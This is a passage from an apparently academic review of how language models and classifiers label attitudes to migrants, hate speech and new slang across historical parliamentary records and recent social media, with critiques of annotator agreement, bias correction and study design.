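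The groups these words refer to have changed several times. "Vertriebene" (expellees) were mostly ethnic Germans who had lost their homes in central and eastern Europe after the Second World War. "Flüchtlinge" (refugees) was a catch-all term in the late 1940s, until a 1953 law distinguished expellees, refugees from the Soviet zone and later resettlers. In debates of the last decade, it more often refers to people from Syria or Ukraine. "Ausländer" (foreigners) covered wartime forced labourers and early foreign workers in the 1950s, and sometimes ethnic Germans whose status the authorities had not yet recognised.

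"Solidarity" may be the right label for both a 1950 plea to house refugees and a similar plea from 2015. But the earlier speaker was mostly asking Germans to help other Germans, so a graph that joins the two years doesn't track a single attitude, even if the model labels every passage correctly.

Kostikova and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the two most frequent search words, "Ausländer" and "Flüchtlinge", to check that the choice of words didn't drive their results. They found the same overall trends, which rules out a changing mix of words as the main cause, though the people these two words referred to also changed over time. The search list omits "Gastarbeiter" (guest workers), the familiar name for the labour migrants of the 1960s, so the data include mentions of them only when the speaker also used a word on the list.

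Speakers also praise and attack more openly in recent debates than they did in the 19th century. A member then might defend foreign workers with a constitutional argument and express no sympathy for them, so a reader has to decide whether the member was supporting the workers or only describing the law.

### The labels and the two test sets

The labels follow a typology by Peter Thijssen. Annotators first chose among solidarity (willingness to support migrants or share resources with them), anti-solidarity (a wish to restrict or exclude them), a mixture of both, and none. They then divided solidarity and anti-solidarity into four types according to the reason the speaker gave.

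| Type | Solidarity | Anti-solidarity |
|---|---|---|
| Group-based | Migrants belong to the community and share its rights and duties | Migrants are outsiders, so employers should dismiss them before Germans |
| Exchange-based | The economy needs their skills | They cost more than they contribute |
| Compassionate | They are vulnerable and need protection | They don't really need help, for example because nobody persecuted them |
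| Empathic | Their different culture deserves respect | Their different culture is a reason to keep them out |

With "mixed" and "none", there are ten detailed labels, and their frequencies vary widely. Of the 2,184 passages people labelled, 692 express compassionate solidarity and only six express empathic anti-solidarity. Macro-F1 gives both labels the same weight, and every model failed on the rarer one, so the detailed scores are low partly because of a handful of passages.

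The human labels came in two batches. The first, from *Fine-Grained Detection of Solidarity for Women and Migrants* (Kostikova, Paassen and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024), contains passages about women and 1,428 passages about migrants. Five student assistants with backgrounds in social science or computer science labelled it after three months of refining the guidelines. Four of them later labelled the second batch, which contains another 756 passages about migrants, dating from the 1860s to the 1950s.

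The main test set consists of three random samples of about 215 passages each from the first batch. The historical test set is the whole of the second batch. Nearly four fifths of the first batch dates from 1990 or later, so most passages in the main set come from after the sharp change that ChronoLens found in German around 1980, while all the historical passages come from before it.

The language models received instructions, label definitions and the passage, but not the speaker's name or party. Some runs also included one worked example per label. As a baseline, the researchers fine-tuned BERT on about 2,000 labelled passages. The table gives macro-F1.

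| Model | Four labels, main set | Four labels, historical set | Ten labels, main set | Ten labels, historical set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with examples | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| gpt-oss-120B, with examples | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4, without examples | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, with examples | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 27B, with examples | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
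| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Human reference | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from the same company, did not differ significantly on any of the four measures. GPT-5 was the best with the ten detailed labels, but the older GPT-4 had the highest scores when there were only four labels.

The table's score of 0.57 for gpt-oss-120B on the historical set was probably a lucky result. Kostikova and colleagues repeated the test five times with different random seeds. With four labels, the model averaged 0.69 on the main set and 0.52 on the historical set, where none of the five runs reached 0.54.

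### People and models decline together

The human reference measures how well one annotator matches the others. The researchers used macro-F1 to compare each annotator's labels with a consensus of the rest, then averaged the scores. With four labels, the average fell from 0.78 on the main set to 0.58 on the historical one, a larger drop than GPT-5's. Cohen's kappa also fell from the first batch to the second, from 0.62 to 0.47 with four labels and from 0.42 to 0.37 with ten.

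GPT-5 scores much lower on old speeches than on new ones, but the human scores make it unsafe to conclude that it reads them much worse. As in the Dutch archive, a model can lose points for a reading that one of the annotators also chose. If the majority of annotators had picked the best reading in only 80% of the historical passages, a model that always picked the best reading would score 80%.

The weaker models' scores fit this explanation. With four labels, BERT and Gemma each lost only 0.01 on the historical set, while the top models lost 0.11 or more. The gap between GPT-5 and BERT shrank from 0.22 to 0.10. Unreliable labels would have this effect because they lower a good model's score more than a poor one's. But the same pattern would appear if the old passages were so hard that greater ability stopped helping, so the scores alone don't establish the cause.

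GPT-5's tie with the human reference also doesn't show that it reads old speeches as well as a person. Each annotator was scored against the consensus of the other annotators, while the models were scored against the majority of all of them, which is a slightly steadier target. The annotators were also students rather than historians of the German Empire, and a specialist might have found a clear position in passages on which the students disagreed.

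The fall in agreement may not be due only to the age of the language. Kappa also depends on how common each label is, which differs between the batches. In their earlier paper, Kostikova and colleagues noted that agreement was less stable before 1930, but said the uneven number of labelled passages per decade could be responsible.

American annotators did not show the same decline. In *Computational analysis of 140 years of US political speeches*, Card, Chang and colleagues (2022) had research assistants judge whether congressional speeches from 1880 to 2020 were for immigration, against it or neutral. Agreement on tone was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48 (like kappa, this measure corrects for chance agreement), and was about the same for early and late speeches.

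People don't necessarily agree less about how to label older speeches. The American task was simpler, because it had three labels and didn't require identifying the speaker's reasons. Many of the early speeches were also blunt. The words that best predicted an anti-immigration label between 1880 and 1934 include "undesirable", "exclusion" and "dangerous", which make a speaker's position clearer than an argument about constitutional law does.

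### Mistakes that people don't make as often

The models and the annotators made different kinds of errors. On passages from 1867 to 1900, annotators who missed the consensus tended to choose a neighbouring position, such as "mixed" instead of "solidarity". Nearly all the models, although instructed to count even slight expressions of solidarity, chose "none" far more often than the annotators did. They also overused "none" on recent passages, but less.

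This bias matters more to a historian than a few points of macro-F1. It makes the parliament of the 1880s look more neutral about migrants than it was. Because it affects the early decades most, it can also make both solidarity and anti-solidarity appear to rise over time when neither did.

Except for Llama 3.3, the models also had trouble with speakers who saw both sides. Across both test sets, annotators preserved 42% of the "mixed" labels, Llama 3.3 47%, GPT-5 27% and gpt-oss-120B 24%. When using the detailed labels, gpt-oss-120B classed 32% of the compassionate passages as group-based. Kostikova and colleagues think the models react to words such as "rights" and "integration". But a speaker may demand rights for refugees because they are destitute, which is compassionate solidarity, or because they are fellow citizens, which is group-based.

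Some mistakes, such as taking irony literally, are unrelated to the age of the text. In one recent speech, a member mocks the far-right AfD party for discovering a "scandal" about child benefit for foreigners' children in Poland and Romania, and exclaims "What an injustice!" gpt-oss-120B missed the irony and labelled the speaker hostile to migrants. Qwen 2.5, another open model, made this kind of mistake so often that it overestimated the share of anti-solidarity among speakers of the Left party by about 25 percentage points.

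Researchers often try to reduce such errors by letting several models vote. Kostikova and colleagues combined gpt-oss-120B, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, but with four labels the vote scored only 0.72 on the main set and 0.59 on the historical set, barely more than gpt-oss-120B alone. A vote can't correct errors that all the models share, and in two thirds of the cases where the vote was wrong, all three models were wrong. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong label almost half the time.

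Some of these shared "errors" are plausible readings. The researchers checked 319 cases from 1990 onwards in which a model had found anti-solidarity and the annotators had not. They judged the model's reading plausible in 142 (45%). In another 139, the model had attributed to the speaker a view that the speaker was criticising. They did not check the 19th-century passages in this way, though the annotators were less sure about those and the share of plausible readings could well be higher.

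### Correcting totals with a small human sample

A historian who wants to know how attitudes changed needs accurate shares for each decade and can tolerate mistakes on single passages. Design-based Supervised Learning (DSL), a statistical method that Naoki Egami and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small human-labelled sample to estimate how far the models' totals are off. For each passage i and each label, it calculates an adjusted score:

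Ỹᵢ = ĝ(Qᵢ, Xᵢ) + (Rᵢ / πᵢ) × (Yᵢ − ĝ(Qᵢ, Xᵢ))

Qᵢ is the share of the three models that chose the label. Xᵢ is other information about the passage, such as its decade. The function ĝ uses Qᵢ and Xᵢ to predict how people would have labelled the passage. Yᵢ is how people actually labelled it, Rᵢ is 1 if they labelled it and 0 if they didn't, and πᵢ is the probability that a passage from that decade was in the sample people labelled.

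Rᵢ is 0 for an unlabelled passage, so the formula gives only the prediction. For a labelled passage, the formula adds the prediction's error, multiplied by the number of passages that the labelled one represents.

Suppose a decade has 1,000 passages and people label a random 100 of them, so that πᵢ is 0.1. For simplicity, let ĝ be the models' own answer. The models label 330 of the 1,000 passages as showing solidarity. Among the 100 that people also labelled, the models count 30 and the people count 42. The models' count is therefore 12 too low in this sample. Each sampled passage represents ten, so the corrected total is 330 + 10 × 12 = 450, or 45%.

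The models alone would have given 33% and the human-labelled sample alone 42%. The corrected figure is higher than 42% because the models found solidarity slightly less often in the sample than in the whole decade, which suggests that the sample happened to contain too little of it.

Adjusted scores are meaningful only when averaged over many passages. A single passage in which people found solidarity and the models found none scores 0 + 10 × (1 − 0) = 10, although a share can't exceed 1. The averages are unbiased only if the passages that people labelled were sampled at random within each decade.

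To test the method, Kostikova and colleagues hid about 80% of the labels on the 2,184 human-labelled passages. They drew the remaining 20% in equal numbers from 14 decades, applied the correction and compared the estimated shares with those from all the human labels. They repeated this 300 times with different samples.

Correction reduced the typical error in a decade's share from 7.7 to 4.2 percentage points with four labels, and from 8.6 to 4.0 points with the detailed labels. Among the four labels, the error fell most for "none", which the models had overused, from 12.4 to 4.4 points. For "mixed", the error rose slightly, from 2.4 to 2.9 points, because the models' total had already been nearly right and the small sample added noise.

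The comparison leaves out a simple alternative, which is to use the human sample alone. That sample had about 31 passages per decade. For a label with a true share near one half, 31 random passages give a typical error of at most 9 points. Solidarity accounts for about half of the passages, and its corrected error was 5 points, so the models probably helped. It is unclear how much, because the human labels were averages over several annotators and therefore less variable than this estimate assumes.

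The correction changed a historical conclusion. In their earlier paper, Kostikova and colleagues used GPT-4's uncorrected labels for 18,300 passages and reported that group-based solidarity, which appeals to shared identity, was the dominant form until the 1990s. In the corrected analysis of all 63,000 passages, compassionate solidarity is dominant for most of the period. The samples differ, but a shift in this direction is what we would expect if models mislabel compassionate solidarity as group-based.

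The new analysis also found that anti-solidarity exceeded solidarity in several recent years, including 2020 (61% to 31%) and 2025 (39% to 34%). To see whether the models' false alarms could explain this, the researchers reduced the anti-solidarity figures by 11.3%, the rate of clear false alarms since 2015. Anti-solidarity still exceeded solidarity in 2019, 2020 and 2025.

The corrected graph shows a notable shift between 1890 and the 1900s, but the researchers declined to interpret it because both the models' scores and the annotators' agreement were low for that period. DSL moves the models' totals towards those the annotators would have produced, so if the annotators misread the speeches of the 1890s, the corrected totals will contain the same misreading.

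Human labelling is still the main expense. The whole project spent more than €29,000 on human labels for about 3,500 passages, or roughly €8 each. GPT-4 labelled 18,300 passages for about €500, less than three cents each.

### American and British debates

Card and colleagues worked before prompted models were good enough for this task. They used a fine-tuned RoBERTa model to find about 200,000 speeches on immigration among 17 million congressional speeches and to label their tone. They trained the model further on congressional speeches, then on human labels that covered the whole period. It labelled tone correctly 65% of the time, and it mostly erred by confusing neutral passages with ones that took a side.

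The study measures average tone as the percentage of speeches for immigration minus the percentage against. If a classifier mislabels the same share of speeches on each side as neutral, the tone moves closer to zero but keeps its sign. Suppose 50% of the speeches in a decade are against immigration, 20% are for it and the rest are neutral, so that the tone is −30. A classifier that calls a fifth of the speeches on each side neutral would find 40% against and 16% for, giving a tone of −24. If it made this mistake mainly on early speeches, as the German models did, Congress in the 1880s would look less hostile to immigration than it was.

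Card and colleagues trained one classifier on the earlier speeches and another on the later ones, and found that the two gave similar totals for the years in between. They also calculated the tone from the human labels alone and got much the same curve as from the classifier. The human curve is the better evidence, because a bias in the classifier would have shown up in any decade with enough labels. Comparing the two classifiers shows only that training on speeches from some decades away did little harm to totals in the middle of the record. It doesn't show how a classifier trained on modern speeches would label those of 1880.

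The curve is negative from 1880 to 1940 and mostly positive since the early 1950s. The words that mark a position changed almost completely over the same period. "Chinese" was among the strongest signs of hostility before 1935, while the modern signs include "illegally" and "terrorism". "Irish" and "Italian" are now signs of a favourable speech, often one celebrating the heritage of groups that earlier politicians had attacked. To account for these changes, a classifier needs either labelled examples from each period or extensive historical knowledge from its pretraining. The study also measured dehumanising metaphors for immigrants, which requires a different method.

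Ghafouri, McNeil and colleagues (2025), in *Framing Migration*, applied the four German labels to British debates, and to American ones for comparison. They prompted Qwen3-32B, an open model, to label 118,603 statements from Hansard. To validate the model's labels, two of the researchers labelled 100 random statements. Their agreement with each other had a kappa of 0.42, while the model's was 0.69 with one and 0.35 with the other. The model's score depended so heavily on the choice of annotator that the test could reveal little about the model itself.

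The study has no scores by period, so it can't show whether the labels are less accurate for older debates. It also leaves statements from before 1950 out of its graphs, because they make up less than a tenth of the total.

British members took a mixed position far more often than American ones. In 1968, for example, one British member argued for a fair deal for immigrants already in the country, then demanded a limit on their dependants. Qwen3-32B first labelled this statement "mixed". Ghafouri and colleagues then asked the model to classify the final intent of each mixed statement without using that label, and it classed this one and most of the others as anti-solidarity.

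That reading is reasonable for the 1968 speech. But the graphs depend on these second answers, and the researchers validated only the first ones. A forced choice also removes the category for speakers who really wanted both things. If British politicians have become more or less guarded since 1950, an error in the second step could look like a change in attitude.

The search terms were "refugee", "migrant", "immigrant", "asylum", "migration" and "immigration". A speech about "alien paupers", James Lowther's phrase in 1893, would be missing unless it also contained one of those words. The early record may therefore be thin partly because members used other words for the same people.

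## Social media posts from one season to the next

On social media, the usual words for a group of people can change within months, while in parliamentary records the change may take decades. A news event puts new names into millions of posts in a few days. Online communities keep making slang out of quotations, puns and abbreviations, as *CIBuzzBench* (2026) describes for Chinese. Some users also invent coded terms to get past moderators, platforms rewrite their rules on abuse, and the population of users changes.

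A post from this autumn is written in nearly the same English as one from last autumn. It may differ in only one or two words, but its meaning often depends on them. A model's training data may include a newspaper from 1893, or a history of the period, but it cannot include a post written after training ended.

### A Twitter model for every quarter

In *TimeLMs*, Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues (2022) measured how quickly a language model trained on tweets goes out of date. They trained the encoder RoBERTa further on 90 million tweets from before 2020, then updated it after each quarter of 2020 and 2021 with 4.2 million new tweets. They tested every version on 300,000 unseen tweets from each of the eight quarters.

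Ordinary perplexity requires a model to predict each token from the tokens before it, but RoBERTa uses the tokens on both sides, so Loureiro and colleagues used pseudo-perplexity. They hid one token at a time, recorded the probability the model gave it, and put these probabilities into the usual perplexity formula. If a model gives the four tokens of a short tweet probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, their product is 1/64, and the pseudo-perplexity is 1/64 to the power −1/4, or about 2.8.

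The version from the first quarter of 2020 had a pseudo-perplexity of 4.52 on tweets from that quarter and 5.14 on tweets from the last quarter of 2021, which is 13.68% worse. To control for the difficulty of the later tweets, we can compare this version with the one from the end of 2021, which scored 4.46 on them. The old version's pseudo-perplexity was 15% higher.

The newer version was also trained on 31% more tweets. But it was only 1% better than the old version on tweets from early 2020, so the extra volume probably explains little of the 15%. Loureiro and colleagues tested this more directly by training a version on twice the usual number of tweets from the third quarter of 2021. Doubling the data closed about 30% of the gap between the ordinary third-quarter and fourth-quarter versions on fourth-quarter tweets, so most of the benefit of an update came from using more recent tweets.

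Lazaridou and colleagues found penalties of 6% to 16% for news and scientific abstracts over a similar period. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but this evidence suggests that tweets as a whole don't go out of date much faster than news does. The change is concentrated in particular words. The version from early 2020 completed "I keep forgetting to bring a ..." with "bag", "purse" and "charger", while the next two versions ranked "mask" first. Only the version from the end of 2021 predicted "Squid" for the missing word in "Looking forward to watching ... Game tonight!", because the television series *Squid Game* had come out that September.

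Updating a model can also make it lose something it had learned. "Mask", for example, dropped back out of the top three in the version from the end of 2020, when people were still wearing masks.

### Five tasks with and without recent examples

Models that predict missing words better don't necessarily assign better labels. *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (Ushio and Camacho-Collados, 2024) tested labelling on five collections of tweets. For each task, Ushio and Camacho-Collados first fine-tuned models only on earlier tweets and tested them on later ones, a setup they call the out-of-time setting.

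For the in-time setting, they divided the test tweets into four parts and mixed three of them with the earlier tweets. They drew a training set of the original size from this mixture and tested the model on the fourth part. They repeated this with each part as the test set, making three random draws each time. The two settings use the same amount of training data, but only the in-time models are trained on labelled examples from the test period.

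| Task | Training tweets | Test tweets | Average loss without recent examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech detection | September 2013 to 3 March 2015 | 4 to 14 March 2015 | 4.5 points |
| Entity recognition | September 2019 to August 2020 | September 2020 to August 2021 | 2.4 points |
| Entity disambiguation | February 2020 to August 2021 | August to November 2021 | 1.7 points |
| Topic classification | September 2019 to August 2020 | September 2020 to August 2021 | 0.8 points |
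| Sentiment | 2014 to 2016 | 2018 | −0.1 points |

Entity recognition means finding the names in a tweet and labeling each by type, such as person or place. In entity disambiguation, the model decides whether a name in a tweet matches a given definition. For example, "Detroit" in a tweet about concert tours doesn't refer to an art museum. Topic classification had 19 topics, and sentiment was either positive or negative.

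Ushio and Camacho-Collados fine-tuned ten encoders with 123 to 354 million parameters: two sizes of RoBERTa, two of BERTweet, Bernice, and five TimeLMs models. Recent examples helped consistently across the models on the three tasks that depend on names and events. They helped less, and less consistently, on topics, and did not help on sentiment.

The length of the gap doesn't explain this pattern. The sentiment test had the longest gap, a full year, and showed no loss. A tweet such as "I think I'm in love" is positive in any year. The hate speech test showed the largest loss, even though its test period began the day after the training period ended.

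The hate speech result needs some caution, because the share of hateful tweets also differed between the two training sets. When Ushio and Camacho-Collados gave both sets the same share, the average relative gain from recent examples fell from 5.2% to 3.1%, and the gain disappeared for the large versions of RoBERTa and BERTweet. However, they matched the shares by discarding tweets from the in-time set, and a smaller training set could have reduced the gain by itself.

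Every out-of-time run misclassified 15 tweets in the hate speech dataset that every in-time run got right. Two of them insult Kat, a contestant on the Australian cooking show *My Kitchen Rules*, and one calls her an "awful awful person". The annotators had labelled both tweets as not hateful. Ushio and Camacho-Collados see them as evidence that models need background knowledge about events. But a reader who has never heard of Kat can see that the tweet is an insult. The models may instead have learned from the recent examples that these annotators didn't count insults to a contestant as hate speech, or that tweets mentioning Kat were usually labelled not hateful.

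Further pretraining on recent unlabelled tweets was not enough to replace recent labelled ones, which cost much more to collect. Recent labelled examples improved entity recognition by 3.5% for models whose pretraining had covered the test period and by 3.8% for the others. They improved entity disambiguation by 2.1% and 1.9% respectively. This agrees with the finding by Longpre and colleagues that the age of the labelled examples matters more than the age of the pretraining data. But Ushio and Camacho-Collados deliberately left out large prompted models, which can do these tasks without any labelled examples.

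### Three ways to misread one post

Suppose somebody posts "Kat is such a gammon" during an episode of a cooking show. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) uses "gammon" as an example of a word whose meaning has changed, from a kind of ham to a political insult. A model could misread the post in three ways.

The model may fail to identify Kat and interpret the post as a remark about the writer's friend. It may identify Kat but not recognize the insult, and interpret the post as a joke about ham, which the cooking show makes more plausible. Or it may interpret the whole post correctly and still give the wrong label, because the platform has recently begun to treat "gammon" as abuse and the model applies the older standard.

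Each error needs a different remedy. A web search could identify Kat. A definition of the insult, or a few posts that use it, could supply the new meaning. Neither would correct the third error, a case of concept shift, for which the model needs the platform's current rule or some recently labelled examples. Researchers could identify the problem by giving a model the same post with each kind of information separately and checking which one corrects the label.

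A language model can also read a word as a name when the writer meant something else by it. In *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* (2025), GPT-4 recognised most of the half-disguised terms for Muslims that the researchers tried. But in one post that used the name "Abdul" as a slur, GPT-4 apparently took it for the name of the person addressed.

### New words and slang

Korean speakers often coin words by taking one syllable from each word of a phrase, as in a three-syllable word for a sudden awkward silence. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) collected 4,271 new Korean words and expressions, dated each one, and tested 21 models on words from before and after each model's training cutoff. The models' main task was to define a word in one sentence.

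On average, the 13 commercial models correctly defined 35% of the words from before their cutoffs and 11% of those from after. When the models were also given one sentence using the word, the figures rose to 52% and 31%. A model can sometimes work out a new word's meaning from its parts, so a correct definition doesn't prove that the word was in its training data.

Even a model with a recent cutoff can miss many recent words. Five models that Kim and colleagues examined year by year defined only 13% to 30% of the words that first appeared in their cutoff year. New words have had little time to spread by the cutoff. In the researchers' collection, words up to a year old appeared in a median of 6 documents, compared with 14 for words at least five years old.

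Web search helped far more. The table shows the share of words from after each model's cutoff that it defined correctly.

| Model | Word alone | With one example sentence | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 23% | 42% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 42% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 15% | 17% | 52% |

These figures come from only about 50 words per model. Kim and colleagues also used web searches to date many of the words, which favours words that a search engine can find. Slang from a private chat group might have no web page that explains it. For nine of the 46 words that were too new for all three models, no model gave a fully correct definition even with search.

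Larger models know more slang, but size isn't the only factor. In *CNeo-Bench*, Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026) had 18 models define 4,759 new Chinese expressions, such as "886", which sounds like "bye-bye" when read aloud. Within the Qwen3 family, accuracy rose from 23% for a model with 4 billion parameters to 35% for one with 32 billion. GPT-5.1 reached 51%, while Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, reached 68%. The gap between those two was largest for expressions that rely on Chinese characters or their romanised spelling, which suggests that the amount of informal Chinese in the training text matters a lot.

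Asking for a definition may also make models look worse than they would on actual posts, which give some context. "Fish farming", for example, has become Chinese slang for keeping several romantic prospects at once. GPT-5.1 correctly defined 55% of such old words with new meanings. But when Zhao and colleagues showed it four sentences and asked which one used the new meaning, it was right 96% of the time. That test is easier in another way too, since the other three sentences all use the ordinary meaning and a model could pick the odd one out.

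Researchers can make sure a word is new to every model by inventing it. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (2026) replaces drug terms in tweets about opioids with made-up slang, so a model has to recognise the subject from the rest of the tweet. This separates the use of context from memory much more clearly than a cutoff date does, because companies' stated cutoffs are only approximate.

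A prompt can also describe how people disguise words instead of listing the disguised words, which soon go out of date. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) sorted these techniques into a taxonomy and added it to the prompts of three language models. The taxonomy helped all three detect coded language better in 2,000 labelled posts from TikTok and Bluesky, though the improvement varied by model.

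### Hate speech with new targets and new standards

Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 models on Reddit posts written between 2017 and 2022. They prompted the general models to label each post "respectful" or "toxic", and also included classifiers built for the purpose. GPT-4o did best overall, but its F1 for hateful posts fell from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that models rely on older word associations and miss newer ones, such as "gammon" as an insult.

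The published scores suggest a simpler cause, a fall in the share of hateful posts. The model FLAN-T5-small never correctly identified a hateful post. If it labelled every post non-hateful, its F1 for non-hateful posts would be 2p / (1 + p), where p is the share of non-hateful posts. That F1 was 0.67 in 2017 and 0.83 in 2022, so under this assumption the share of hateful posts fell from about 50% to about 29%.

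With those shares, GPT-4o's two F1 scores for each year imply that it found about 80% of the hateful posts in both 2017 and 2022. The share of harmless posts that it recognised fell only from about 70% to 64%. Most of the drop in F1 therefore comes from the smaller number of hateful posts in the later samples, the effect that Prati and de Faria warn about. All the posts also predate GPT-4o's training cutoff of October 2023, so the test can't show how it would do on posts written after that date.

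In a second experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues took 341 sentences from Reddit and replaced one word in each with a recently coined word that kept the meaning. The label should have stayed the same, but GPT-4o changed it in 9% of the pairs and GPT-3.5 in 15%. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent, since FLAN-T5 large changed its label more often than the smaller FLAN-T5 base. It's unclear how many of the changes occurred because the words were new, since the experiment had no control in which a familiar synonym replaced the original word.

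A change in who is being attacked can matter more than a change in vocabulary. For *Moderating New Waves of Online Hate with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Vishwamitra, Guo and colleagues (2023) collected tweets about the pandemic, the 2021 attack on the US Capitol and the Russian invasion of Ukraine. People insulted new kinds of opponent with new words, such as "maskhole" in disputes over masks. The researchers added the new targets and terms to a model's prompt instead of retraining it for each wave of hate.

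*PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on six topics from the same events. The table gives F1 scores for some of them.

| Model | Anti-Asian | Age | Masks | Vaccines | Capitol | Russia and Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
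| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

A lack of knowledge about the events can't be the main reason for Claude Opus 4.6's low scores. The events were years old when the model appeared, and it did well on anti-Asian tweets from the same pandemic as the tweets about masks. It also scored lower overall than Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model.

A difference in definitions of hate speech fits the results better. Vishwamitra and colleagues counted hostility towards any "designated sector of society", which can include people who refuse to wear masks. Many definitions, including the United Nations one that Zhang and colleagues use elsewhere in their paper, cover only characteristics such as race, religion and gender. A model that follows the narrower definition would label an insult to mask refusers as rude but not hateful. This can't be the whole explanation,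 because age is also such a characteristic and the scores for ageist tweets were low too.

The fine-tuned Llama's results support the same explanation. Zhang and colleagues trained it on just 540 posts about these topics, written and labelled by other language models, and its overall F1 rose from 0.61 to 0.77. The model could hardly learn much about the pandemic from so few examples, but it could learn which kinds of hostility to count. Putting the annotators' full definition into the larger models' prompts would test this explanation.

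*Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) recommends a similar approach for moderation in general. When a platform changes its rules, it can put the new rules in the prompt instead of collecting thousands of new labels. This works only if the platform can write its standard down, and users may not agree on one. In *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!* (2025), young people judged as toxic some language that is generally considered harmless, and more recent data can't settle whose judgement a model should follow.

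The opposite mistake is to apply today's standard to older posts. *HALTT* describes words such as "snowflake" that gained an insulting sense and kept their ordinary one. It warns that language models tend to treat a word that is offensive now as if it had always been offensive. The model used to select such words for the paper's lexicon therefore received only their definitions at first, without the words themselves.

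### Deleted posts and keyword searches

Hateful posts are more likely than others to disappear, because moderators remove them, platforms suspend the accounts that posted them, and some writers delete them. Hateful posts then make up a smaller share of the sample, which by itself lowers a model's F1 score on them. Moderators probably also remove the most blatant posts first, so the hateful posts that remain are harder to detect.

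Restrictions on sharing make this worse. Twitter allowed Loureiro and colleagues to publish the text of only 50,000 of the 2.4 million tweets in their test sets. They published identification numbers for the rest, so other researchers must download those tweets again and can't recover any that have since been deleted. Twitter ended free access for researchers in 2023, so continuing the quarterly series in the same way would now be expensive. Di Bonaventura and colleagues expect the same difficulty in repeating their year-by-year test. Their experiment with new words is easier to update because the words come from dictionaries.

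The way researchers find posts also affects what they measure. Loureiro and colleagues searched for very common English words at five-minute intervals, which gives something close to a random sample of English tweets. Vishwamitra and colleagues searched for hashtags such as #ChinaVirus and #boomerremover, and 41% of the tweets they labelled were hateful, far more than in an ordinary feed. A search for known hashtags also misses posts that use coded terms researchers haven't noticed yet, and an out-of-date model is most likely to fail on those posts.

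Comparisons over longer periods can confuse changes in language with differences between genres. According to *HALTT*, most hate speech datasets cover only one to four years. *HALTT* compares American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 with online posts from 2001 to 2024, most of them from extremist forums. Newspaper editors rarely printed insults, so a word that people had used as an insult in conversation for decades may seem to have become abusive only in the 21st century.

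## Keeping the task and changing the genre

Suppose a model that labels attitudes to immigrants has a macro-F1 of 0.55 on newspapers from the 1890s and 0.70 on tweets from the 2020s. The gap may not be an effect of age, because the texts differ in other ways. The articles are much longer than the tweets and contain scanning errors. They discuss Chinese labourers, while the tweets discuss the Mexican border. Two research teams with different rules may also have assigned the labels. Any of these differences could have caused the gap, or hidden a larger one. The comparison in *HALTT* between old newspapers and recent online posts has the same weakness.

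### Two periods and two genres

A crossed design can separate the effects of period and genre. Researchers use the same question and labelling rules for texts from at least two periods and two genres. Every genre has to exist in every period, which excludes tweets but allows newspapers and parliamentary speeches. The macro-F1 scores in this table are invented.

| | 1890s | 2020s | Gain from 1890s to 2020s |
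|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper articles | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Parliamentary speeches | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Newspapers' lead over speeches | 0.20 | 0.08 | |

The time effect is 0.10 for newspapers and 0.22 for speeches, or 0.16 on average. The genre effect is 0.20 in the 1890s and 0.08 in the 2020s, or 0.14 on average. The interaction is the difference between the two time effects, 0.22 − 0.10 = 0.12. The model's performance therefore suffers more from the age of the text on speeches than on newspapers, perhaps because Hansard's reporters used to summarise speeches in the third person.

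A researcher who had only the old newspapers and the new speeches would compare 0.70 with 0.72 and conclude that age hardly matters. One who had only the old speeches and the new newspapers would find a gap of 0.30. The true average time effect is 0.16. The genre effect of 0.14 is subtracted from it in the first comparison, which leaves 0.02, and added to it in the second, which gives 0.30.

Estimating an interaction takes a lot of labelled text, because the errors of all four scores add up. If the scores in the table were accuracies, each measured on 200 passages, the standard error would be about 0.03 for the average time effect and about 0.06 for the interaction. A 95% interval for the interaction would then run from just below zero to about 0.25, so the researchers could be confident that age matters but not that it matters more for speeches.

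Tweets can still be compared with old newspapers in two steps, using present-day newspapers as the link. The step from old newspapers to new ones changes only the period, and the step from new newspapers to new tweets changes only the genre. If the model scored 0.66 on the tweets, a direct comparison with the old newspapers' 0.70 would suggest that the old texts were easier. The two steps would show a gain of 0.10 from the newer period and a loss of 0.14 from the change of genre. They can't show whether the effect of genre depends on the period, since there are no tweets from the 1890s.

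The four sets of texts should also have similar lengths and similar shares of each label, because macro-F1 changes with label frequency. The same annotators should label all four, so researchers can tell whether the texts that are hard for a model are also hard for people. None of the studies below meets all these conditions.

### Three ways to measure attitudes to immigrants

Immigration would suit a crossed design well, because politicians, journalists and ordinary people have argued about it in every period. However, the existing studies differ in both their research questions and their units of text.

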